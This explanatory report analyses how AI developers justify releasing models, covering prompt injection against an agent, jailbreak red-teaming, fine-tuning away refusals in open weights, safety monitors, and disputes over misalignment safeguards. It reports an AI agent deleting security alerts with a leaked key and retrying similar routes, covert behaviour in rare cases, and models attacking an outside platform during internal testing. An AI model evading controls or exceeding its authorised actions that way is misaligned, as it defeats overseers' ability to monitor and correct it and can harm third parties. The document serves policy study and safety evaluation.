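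An attacker can try to exploit an agent's access to accounts through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, in the hope that the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The agent might then send the user's private files to the attacker or act in an account where the user is logged in. Checking the user's intentions would not help, because the user has done nothing wrong.

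### Confirmations, live monitoring and withheld functions

OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, it asked 91% of the time overall and every time before completing a financial transaction. OpenAI considered the 91% figure an underestimate. When the agent browsed a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, "Watch Mode" paused its work if the user stopped paying attention or left the conversation.

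At launch, OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory so that a prompt injection could not extract information saved from earlier conversations. It limited the terminal's internet access to downloading images and certain datasets, which made it harder for an attacker to send data out through the terminal.

Training alone did not make the agent reliably resist prompt injection, which is one reason for these limits. On the hardest tests, in which an attacker tried to make the agent fetch private information and send it away, it resisted only 67% of attempts, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI browsing agent based on o3. These figures don't include the effect of the monitors and limits around the model.

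Most of these protections were not conditions of release under the Preparedness Framework. A wrong purchase or stolen emails fall far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI handled these protections as ordinary product decisions. OpenAI reserved the right to revisit Watch Mode, the terminal limits and the memory setting later. The framework calls for a new review only if a change makes the existing reports on the model's abilities or safeguards out of date.

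The framework did require safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed advice on dangerous research that also has legitimate uses. A fast classifier checked all user messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers for content about biology, and passed anything relevant to a slower reasoning model that could block it. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 84% of the material it should have blocked, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with weapons, and planned a trusted access program for vetted biologists.

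### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked successive versions of the safeguards over four rounds. It found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The testers had advantages ordinary attackers would lack, including access to the monitors' written reasoning.

FAR.AI, a research organization, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models, but warned that the defenses relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and that the other layers might not be enough if an attacker defeated that monitoring. OpenAI also recruited 16 testers with relevant doctorates, who submitted 179 conversations or sets of conversations. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's limits for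 biological risk, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

OpenAI then tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices with its safeguards in place. People with scientific training in other fields took two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit, but OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large one. A quiz is also a poor measure of whether ChatGPT agent can save someone days of searching.

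### GPT-5.3-Codex and the cyber threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first model that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had three tests for ruling out that level, which covered professional hacking puzzles, consistency in exploiting known types of web flaw, and complete attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

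OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, because real targets have defenders and the simulated networks are tidier than real ones. An outside evaluation by Irregular, a security company, supports this doubt, since the model could not solve any of the challenges in the company's most realistic test of multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex also scored only slightly higher on the consistency test than its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent to count as High. The scores were 90% and 87%, a gap of about one challenge in 34.

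The safeguards resembled those for ChatGPT agent but allowed much more, because security professionals need to do many of the same things as attackers. OpenAI trained the model to help with ordinary security work, give more limited answers on high-risk subjects, and refuse clearly harmful actions, such as stealing passwords. A two-stage monitor checked requests and answers. OpenAI could send risky traffic to a weaker model and review or suspend accounts.

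Unlike Anthropic, which gave exemptions to vetted customers, OpenAI gave the advanced cyber abilities to anyone who logged in. To keep those abilities, users who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI therefore relied on the monitor to detect a pattern of risky use before it applied its strictest identity checks.

On a difficult test set, that monitor caught 89% of the answers in the restricted categories, but three-quarters of the answers it flagged were outside those categories. OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay the detection of real attackers.

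Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the monitor and found six complete ones. OpenAI decided that these were "not blocking" and would be fixed later. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked at least once in 200 tries on 78% of the harmful requests in a set OpenAI provided. OpenAI still argued that such jailbreaks would be "challenging" to find, that it would probably detect people who used them, and that it could fix the flaws quickly.

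OpenAI applied the same standard to both products but made different decisions. It patched the universal jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent that UK AISI reported, but released GPT-5.3-Codex with known ones still to fix. One argument for the difference is that OpenAI expects the worst cyberattacks to be long campaigns, which gives it time to spot an account that keeps retrying a jailbreak. But it made the same argument about biological weapons, which it expected to take a novice weeks or months of persistent use. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't explain why known jailbreaks were acceptable only for GPT-5.3-Codex.

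OpenAI also delayed API access, so at launch customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex only in OpenAI's Codex products. A single API customer may build an app with thousands of users, and banning that customer's account would cut off all of them because of one attacker. For the later API launch, OpenAI planned to let such customers label their traffic with an identifier for each user, so that it could act against one person. The system card did not require these labels or give safety as a reason for the delay.

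### The disputed clause

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against a misaligned model that High cyber capability required.

The framework's entry on High cyber capability calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The clause contains no exception, but the neighboring column, which explains the risk, describes models that could get around OpenAI's internal controls in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that is enough to cause one of the severe harms.

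OpenAI answered that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models with both abilities. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions of the framework. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the framework did not require these safeguards.

The text gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The clause is in a column of "risk-specific" safeguards, so it is reasonable to consider which risk each safeguard addresses. The only risk listed there from a misaligned model involves autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy.

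The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The clause has the same form as the requirements beside it, for security and for safeguards against misuse, which apply to every High cyber model. The appendix that the clause cites also counts against OpenAI's reading. It lists several ways to show that a misaligned model would be safe enough, including showing that the model lacks the autonomy to do the harm. That option would be almost useless if the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, but it makes sense if every High cyber model needs a safety case.

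So OpenAI could probably have met the requirement, as the Midas Project reads it, without building anything new if it had good evidence that the model lacked autonomy. But OpenAI admitted that it did not have "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Irregular's results suggest that the model could not manage realistic multi-stage attacks, but the US government's AI testing center saw it continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself thought the network tests pointed to "improved long-horizon autonomy".

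OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for cybersecurity and autonomy. It applied the High cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It did not apply the extra autonomy safeguards because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the ability. Even if OpenAI read the clause correctly, precautionary activation was a reason to apply both sets.

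Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was also unconvinced, writing that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the Midas Project's side and notes that two independent commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. She adds that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. The previous summer, a week after ChatGPT agent came out, the commentary *ChatGPT Agent* had already described the trigger for misalignment safeguards as ambiguous and noted that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy.

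The clause covers large-scale use inside OpenAI and does not mention release to customers. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI should have restricted its staff's use of the model until the safeguards were ready, but might still have been allowed to sell the product. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment.

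The California law SB 53 had required large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks since January 2026, so whether OpenAI had broken the law could depend on what the clause meant. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. Nolan reported that the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. There seems to have been no public ruling on the complaint.

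The Midas Project made a further accusation in September 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had promised in a separate compliance document, published in May, a risk tier for each new model in four areas, including loss of control, but then released several models without publishing the tiers. OpenAI again maintained that it had complied.

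### Misuse by people and unauthorized action by the model

The worked example earlier counted only attempts by people to misuse a model. For an agentic product, a developer also has to estimate

yearly harm from the model's own actions = tasks × share of tasks with a dangerous unauthorized action × share that get past the safeguards × chance that such an action causes serious harm.

Suppose the developer in the example has improved its filters until misuse of the agent causes 0.01 serious harms a year, exactly its limit. Customers give the agent 10 million tasks a year, and in one in a million it does something dangerous that nobody authorized. The safeguards miss a fifth of these actions, and each missed action has the same 0.004 chance of causing serious harm as before. The model's own actions add 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.008 serious harms a year. The total is 0.018, which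 is over the limit, so the product fails. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show how a very rare fault can matter when the model does a large amount of ordinary work.

Safeguards against misuse do little to reduce the second figure. Refusal training and identity checks address what the user wants, and most of the 10 million tasks are harmless requests from honest customers. Trusted access could increase the risk from the model, because a vetted security company may give the model wider permissions and have fewer actions blocked. The developer needs evidence that the model stays within its instructions, limits on what it can access, and monitors that can stop it.

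During testing, OpenAI asked GPT-5.3-Codex to break into a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. The model set them off, then found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. After the testers closed this route, the model kept trying similar ones. It was working on an assigned attack, so this is not evidence that it would attack anyone unprompted, but it does show that a capable agent may treat the controls around it as obstacles to its task. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model acted covertly in rare cases.

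Some of the protection against such behavior depends on the user. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks network access and limits which files the model can change. Users can allow internet access or let the model run commands outside the sandbox on their own computers. A developer that counts the sandbox as a condition of release has to consider how many users will loosen these restrictions.

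The two sets of conditions also need to start at different times. Outsiders can't misuse a model through a product until the developer releases it, but the model can take unauthorized actions as soon as staff give it tools. In July 2026, during internal testing, experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. The state sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cited a report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

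OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, a rule that applied only at release would have required the right protections too late. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model as separate risks that it had to cover for its next major model. It stated that the risk of unauthorized actions applied during internal development as well as after release, and it added monitors to the product that could stop the model partway through a task.

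## gpt-oss, a model anyone can download

In August 2025, a month after it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. ChatGPT agent's safeguards depended heavily on classifiers, monitoring and account bans. OpenAI can't apply these to someone who runs gpt-oss on their own computer, because that person sends OpenAI no traffic and needs no account. If a tester finds a serious flaw, OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies already in use or make anyone install the new one.

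Some protection remains because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, which still stops people who use the model without modifying it. Companies that host the model for customers can also add filters, and OpenAI left those decisions to them in the model card (similar to a system card). But a determined attacker will pick a copy without filters and retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI's researchers retrained the model this way before the release, and a modest amount of extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% with little loss of general ability.

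### What is left of the conditional rule

Publishing the weights nearly closes off one of the two ways to satisfy a conditional rule, which is to show that the safeguards are strong enough. What matters then is the most dangerous ability that a realistic attacker could get from the model by retraining it and connecting it to other tools. If *C*\*(*m*) stands for that ability and *T* for the threshold, as before, the developer may publish the weights only if

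*C*\*(*m*) < *T*.

This is close to a stop-ship rule. As in the earlier worked example, if a model fails, its developer has to make the model itself less capable of harm or keep it on the developer's own servers. Any safeguard that remains after a download, such as a gap in the model's knowledge, is part of the weights, so it already counts in *C*\*(*m*).

The answer also has to stay correct for longer, because *C*\*(*m*) can keep rising after release as people find better ways to train and equip the model. The developer therefore needs a margin for methods nobody has tried yet.

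### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a serious attacker would not use that version. They instead used adversarial fine-tuning, retraining gpt-oss-120b to remove its refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in a coding environment. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because the model was far from the High threshold there and they doubted that extra training would change that.

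The imagined attacker had technical experts and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training tools, which are probably better than most attackers could get. They compared the resulting model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

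| Biology test | Expert score used for comparison | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
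| Solving problems in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly higher |

Retraining raised many of the biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing questions and could browse the web. The retrained model beat the expert score on the long written answers, where the released version scored zero because it refused every question. It still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols. On four further tests by SecureBio, retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

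Cyber training achieved much less. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that the retrained model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be acceptable to someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, more than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

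OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

This test was much better than counting refusals, but it still only estimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The cyber failures are also less reassuring about later models, because developers are working hard to make agents better at managing time and using tools.

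The margin in biology was also thin. OpenAI had described its models before ChatGPT agent as "on the cusp" of High, and retrained gpt-oss was close to o3. A thin margin might be acceptable for a hosted model, since OpenAI could add safeguards if its assessment turned out to be wrong.

### What the outside reviewers objected to

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, along with other outside experts, and made 17 recommendations, six of them high-urgency. Its brief was limited to suggesting additional tests and ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities more fully, all of which OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had METR remove from its account a reference to an unpublished draft.

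The review improved the evidence. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had exceeded the expert score on the other three of OpenAI's four main biology tests, and a model that did so on ProtocolQA too might have counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train on material closer to its content. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated scores, retested all the models and added training on protocols with deliberate errors. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight.

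METR's main objection was that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that the decision was "holistic", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had set them. The lack of published criteria matters more for gpt-oss than for ChatGPT agent because, once strong safeguards are no longer an alternative, the whole rule depends on the threshold *T*. Outsiders could see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but they didn't know how far o3 was from *T*.

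METR also pointed out a route that the exercise did not cover. A biology start-up might spend heavily on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publish the improved weights. An attacker could start from those weights for free, so the assumed budget does not limit how capable the attacker's model could be.

### The argument from existing models

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what other models and sources already pose. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after the weights are out. They found that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. If criminals can already download a model that is nearly as useful to them, withholding gpt-oss would deprive honest users of it and prevent little harm.

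The evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that the added risk is small but not zero. The closest rival varied by test, so an attacker might gain something from having all the abilities in one model. Gpt-oss was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, even before retraining. The questions in that test come from protocols that experts had used in the laboratory and that cannot be found online, so models are less likely to answer them from memory than questions in the other tests. However, the researchers retrained only gpt-oss. The other open models might have scored higher if they had been retrained too, in which case gpt-oss added less risk than the comparison suggests.

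Repeated use of the argument is more worrying than this single use. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on some scale, the threshold is 80, and every developer considers it acceptable to publish a model up to four points better than the best one available. The first release can score 64, the next 68, and the fifth 80. Each developer can truthfully say that it added little, and no one ever had to justify the 20-point rise. Having more developers only makes the rise happen sooner. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could push abilities to High or Critical without any clear jump.

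Defenders can reply that the argument is correct for each developer at the time of its decision. The fourth developer can't undo the first three releases by holding back its own model. Gradual releases may also give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare for each small increase, which a sudden jump would not.

The reply holds below the threshold, but the argument isn't needed there, since a developer may publish a model that passes *C*\*(*m*) < *T* whatever its rivals have done. The argument matters only when a model has crossed the threshold or is so close that it's unclear whether it has. It then works much like a competitor clause, with another company's release as the reason for relaxing the rule. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's framework, avoids this problem, but a careful developer may then have to withhold a model while a comparable one is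 already available to download.

### Meta's two levels

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, when it was one of the best-known publishers of open weights. According to the Tom's Guide article *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, the company would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and would stop developing a critical-risk one. Few mitigations remain effective once someone has downloaded a model, so the first rule came close to banning the release of high-risk models as open weights. The second rule, as worded in version 1.1, applied only if a model reached the critical level "and cannot be mitigated".

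Meta's thresholds also depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This test is hard to meet because a developer can always ask whether another tool would have enabled the same catastrophe. In effect, Meta had built marginal risk into its definition of danger.

Meta later renamed the policy the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. This second version sets a lower bar for high risk, classing a model that way if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of the threats Meta describes. The prescribed responses are also softer in tone, with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level and "Develop with mitigations" at the critical level. A halt can still follow, since Meta will continue developing a critical model only if working safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. But the policy now presents a halt as the result of missing safeguards, whereas the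 first version made stopping the main rule.

The new version deals with open weights in two useful ways. Meta assesses mitigations for the specific form of release it plans, so a model could fail as a download but pass as a hosted service. Meta also promises to update its published risk report when a model moves from closed to open release. Without that promise, a developer could test a model with filters in place, then publish the weights months later based on the old results.

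Meta's choice of baseline also limits the release-by-release problem. Its framework covers only catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", and it compares the cost of cyberattacks with their cost in a world without frontier AI. Earlier AI releases therefore don't raise the baseline. Meta also compares each new model with similar models, including other companies', but it uses that comparison to anticipate risks and choose tests.

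### Protections inside the weights

To remain effective after a model is downloaded, a safeguard has to be hard to train away. The best evidence so far that this is possible comes from filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data with text related to biological threats removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

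A serious attacker could try harder than that. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest of these attacks needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One modern AI chip can do that in less than a day, and the attacker OpenAI imagined had a million dollars or more. Collecting 300 million tokens of text on a specialized subject may be harder than getting the computing power. Still, the study shows that filtering makes attacks harder, though it doesn't show how hard they would be on a model the size of gpt-oss.

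The bigger limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Gpt-oss can browse, and browsing accounted for part of its gain in biology after retraining. Filtering therefore protects best against people who rely on the model's own knowledge, and less well against those who can find the right documents but need help understanding them.

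Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared it with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. On the positive side, the researchers thought an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting the biology data back.

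Another approach, tamper-resistant training, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that later retraining is less likely to remove its safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that safeguards made this way withstood hundreds of steps of retraining, far fewer than the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. Also in 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that tests of such methods can easily make them look more durable than they are. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, such as methods that prevent harmful retraining. OpenAI did not rely on any such methods for gpt-oss.

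### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo

By late 2026, much stronger models were available to download, and their developers had published very different kinds of evidence about how dangerous they were. The most informative evidence came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24. Moonshot offered the model through its apps and API immediately and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4. Before publishing the weights, the company tried to reduce the model's hacking ability.

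According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as general training continued, although nobody was training it to attack. Moonshot traced the ability partly to security material in its general data and partly to security tasks in a later stage of training, and removed both for the open release. It then tested the model on building working attacks against recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The released model succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal.

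The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do four tasks in five. It also remained better at these tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Hacking seems harder to filter out than biology because it draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The comparison covers only the model as released, so it doesn't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by retraining, which OpenAI had tried to find out for gpt-oss.

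Moonshot's stated rule, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), is that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a marginal-risk test with a generous baseline. The closed models still have their filters and account checks, so a less capable model that anyone can download can still add considerable risk. The permitted level of capability also rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model, even behind strict safeguards. Moonshot's best counterargument is that defenders benefit too, especially organizations with old software that rarely gets a security review.

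The French company Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6 and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security leaders and governments before publishing the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). This is a sensible precaution for open weights, because during the preview the developer can still change its mind about releasing them.

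But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral released the weights on October 29 and that the extra training had raised the model's coding and cyber defense scores, including from 28% to 41% on one test of coding agents. Unless the testers also received the later versions, they examined a noticeably weaker model than the one people can now download. A staged release works as a safety check only if the developer freezes the model or repeats the tests on the final weights.

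Mistral reported in its announcement that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate Mistral had measured among open models. That figure is useful to a company that wants to deploy the model unmodified. It is flawed evidence about attackers, because Wallace and colleagues brought a similar figure for gpt-oss close to zero in 2025. Mistral also reported a score of 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and patching software flaws, and presented it as a strength for defenders, but finding and reproducing flaws are also useful skills for attackers. Neither Mistral nor Moonshot was among the twelve developers whose safety policies METR compared in 2025.

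Amazon was among them. In its framework, Amazon promises not to deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place", and it has published threshold evaluations for earlier models. On December 1, 2026, it released the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work. In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) focused on performance, speed and cost. Developers usually report threshold tests in a separate document, so this focus is not evidence that Amazon skipped them. But when anyone can download a model, the case for release rests almost entirely on those tests, and they need to cover what Ergo can do after someone has retrained it.

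On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model of the previous generation. OpenAI had treated an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. Coding and hacking are different abilities, but Moonshot found that they rose together, so nobody should assume without a test that Ergo is below OpenAI's High threshold.

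## Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and how safeguards are judged sufficient

If a model stays on its developer's servers, its release can depend on whether the safeguards around it are good enough. Anthropic required safeguards to be "robust" and OpenAI required them to "sufficiently minimize" risk, but neither company set a numerical threshold. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published numerical limits for its Grok models, while Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied on a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A council inside the company reviewed the safety case.

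### xAI's two limits

xAI (2025) set the limits in a *Risk Management Framework* dated August 20. To be acceptable for deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had developed with SecureBio. It also had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

The limits applied regardless of a model's abilities, so xAI did not have to decide whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. In the earlier notation, it skipped the comparison of *C* with *T* and always required *S* ≥ *R*. One practical advantage is that how often a model refuses is much easier to measure than how much it would help a terrorist.

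The biology limit is weaker than it appears because users can reword a refused question. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering each wording of a restricted question. If the chances are independent, someone who tries 14 wordings has a 51% chance of getting an answer, and 45 wordings raise that to 90%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, but a universal jailbreak would raise the success rate far above these figures. xAI did not specify whether the limit covered questions with a jailbreak added. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch blog, objected that a fixed set of questions can't show whether real users get past the safeguards, and that xAI seemed to have no plan for detecting and responding to misuse.

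A more basic problem with the MASK limit is that the test provides little evidence about whether a model would escape its developer's control, which is the danger xAI wanted the limit to address. Testers put the model in a situation where lying is useful, then ask it the same thing neutrally and compare the answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A lie here suggests that the model puts its instructions ahead of the truth. As the critique points out, a model with hidden aims could behave well during the test. The 50% limit is also generous because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an older model, lied 63% of the time but answered honestly only 14% of the time.

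### Grok 4 came out before its safeguards

In its *RMF Draft* (2025), published in February, xAI said it intended to build in "adequate safeguards" before making a model generally available. It launched Grok 4 in July and made it available to users immediately, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). A week later, xAI had still not published a safety report, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI published the model card and the numerical limits on August 20, about six weeks after the launch.

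According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the July version of Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails, and the model still answered a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent about a week after xAI published the model card. It stopped doing so soon afterward.

The delay matters because xAI thought the model needed safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described the model's biology capabilities as "expert-level". With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web version on a test of practical virology, while human experts scored 22.1%. xAI judged the overall risk low because it had added protections, including instructions to refuse and filters for biological and chemical weapons.

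| Test | Grok 4 | xAI's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | Not published | Below 5% |
| Lies on MASK | 43% | Below 50% |
| Harmful chat requests answered, with or without a jailbreak | 0% to 1% | None |
| Harmful tasks accepted when acting as an agent | 14% | None |
| Successful prompt injections | 2% | None |

xAI published no score for the test named in its own biology limit. The chat result comes from a different set of questions, in which the user clearly intends to commit a crime. A model can refuse all of those and still answer someone who hides their purpose, which may explain how Grok 4 could score 0% and also answer the question about the nerve agent.

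Results from later models show how narrow the chat test was. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports reusing an internal set of single-message requests from earlier cards. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), that model answered at most 2% of harmful chat requests, even with a jailbreak. But it complied with 30% of harmful agent tasks, about twice Grok 4's share, and 33% of prompt injections succeeded. A rule that limited only harmful chat answers would have allowed this model's release as an agent.

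### A limit that xAI exceeded and later dropped

xAI exceeded its MASK limit almost at once. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, put the coding model's rate of lying at 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway, arguing that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. In the same document, it acknowledged that they could use it as one through the API.

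The framework had no exemption for coding models. It allowed that the benefits of a release might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", but xAI did not cite that provision in the model card. The company may well have been right that the score was harmless, given how little MASK measures. In that case the limit was wrong, and xAI should have changed it before the release instead of making an exception. Grok 4 Fast, another model from 2025, lied 47% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, so it met the limit only when it reasoned first.

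xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the framework in December, but xAI (2026) removed them in the version that took effect on June 30, 2026. The company now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and its decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new version is stricter about timing, since it requires the evaluations to be completed before public release.

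Outsiders can now check much less. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dangerous knowledge. The public framework does not state those thresholds, and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the experts' average. xAI also reported that the model lied 1.9% of the time on a corrected version of MASK, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The correction is sensible, as the zoo question shows, but it makes the new score impossible to compare with the old limit.

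The new card covers more kinds of attack, including jailbreaks spread over several messages, and its refusal rates vary with the questions used. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in one set of biology questions. In another set, where users showed no bad intent, it refused 90.7% of the most sensitive questions. The second figure probably excludes xAI's production filters, which may explain part of the gap. On these figures, the model would meet a 1-in-20 limit on the first set but not the second.

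### Google DeepMind's alerts and safety case

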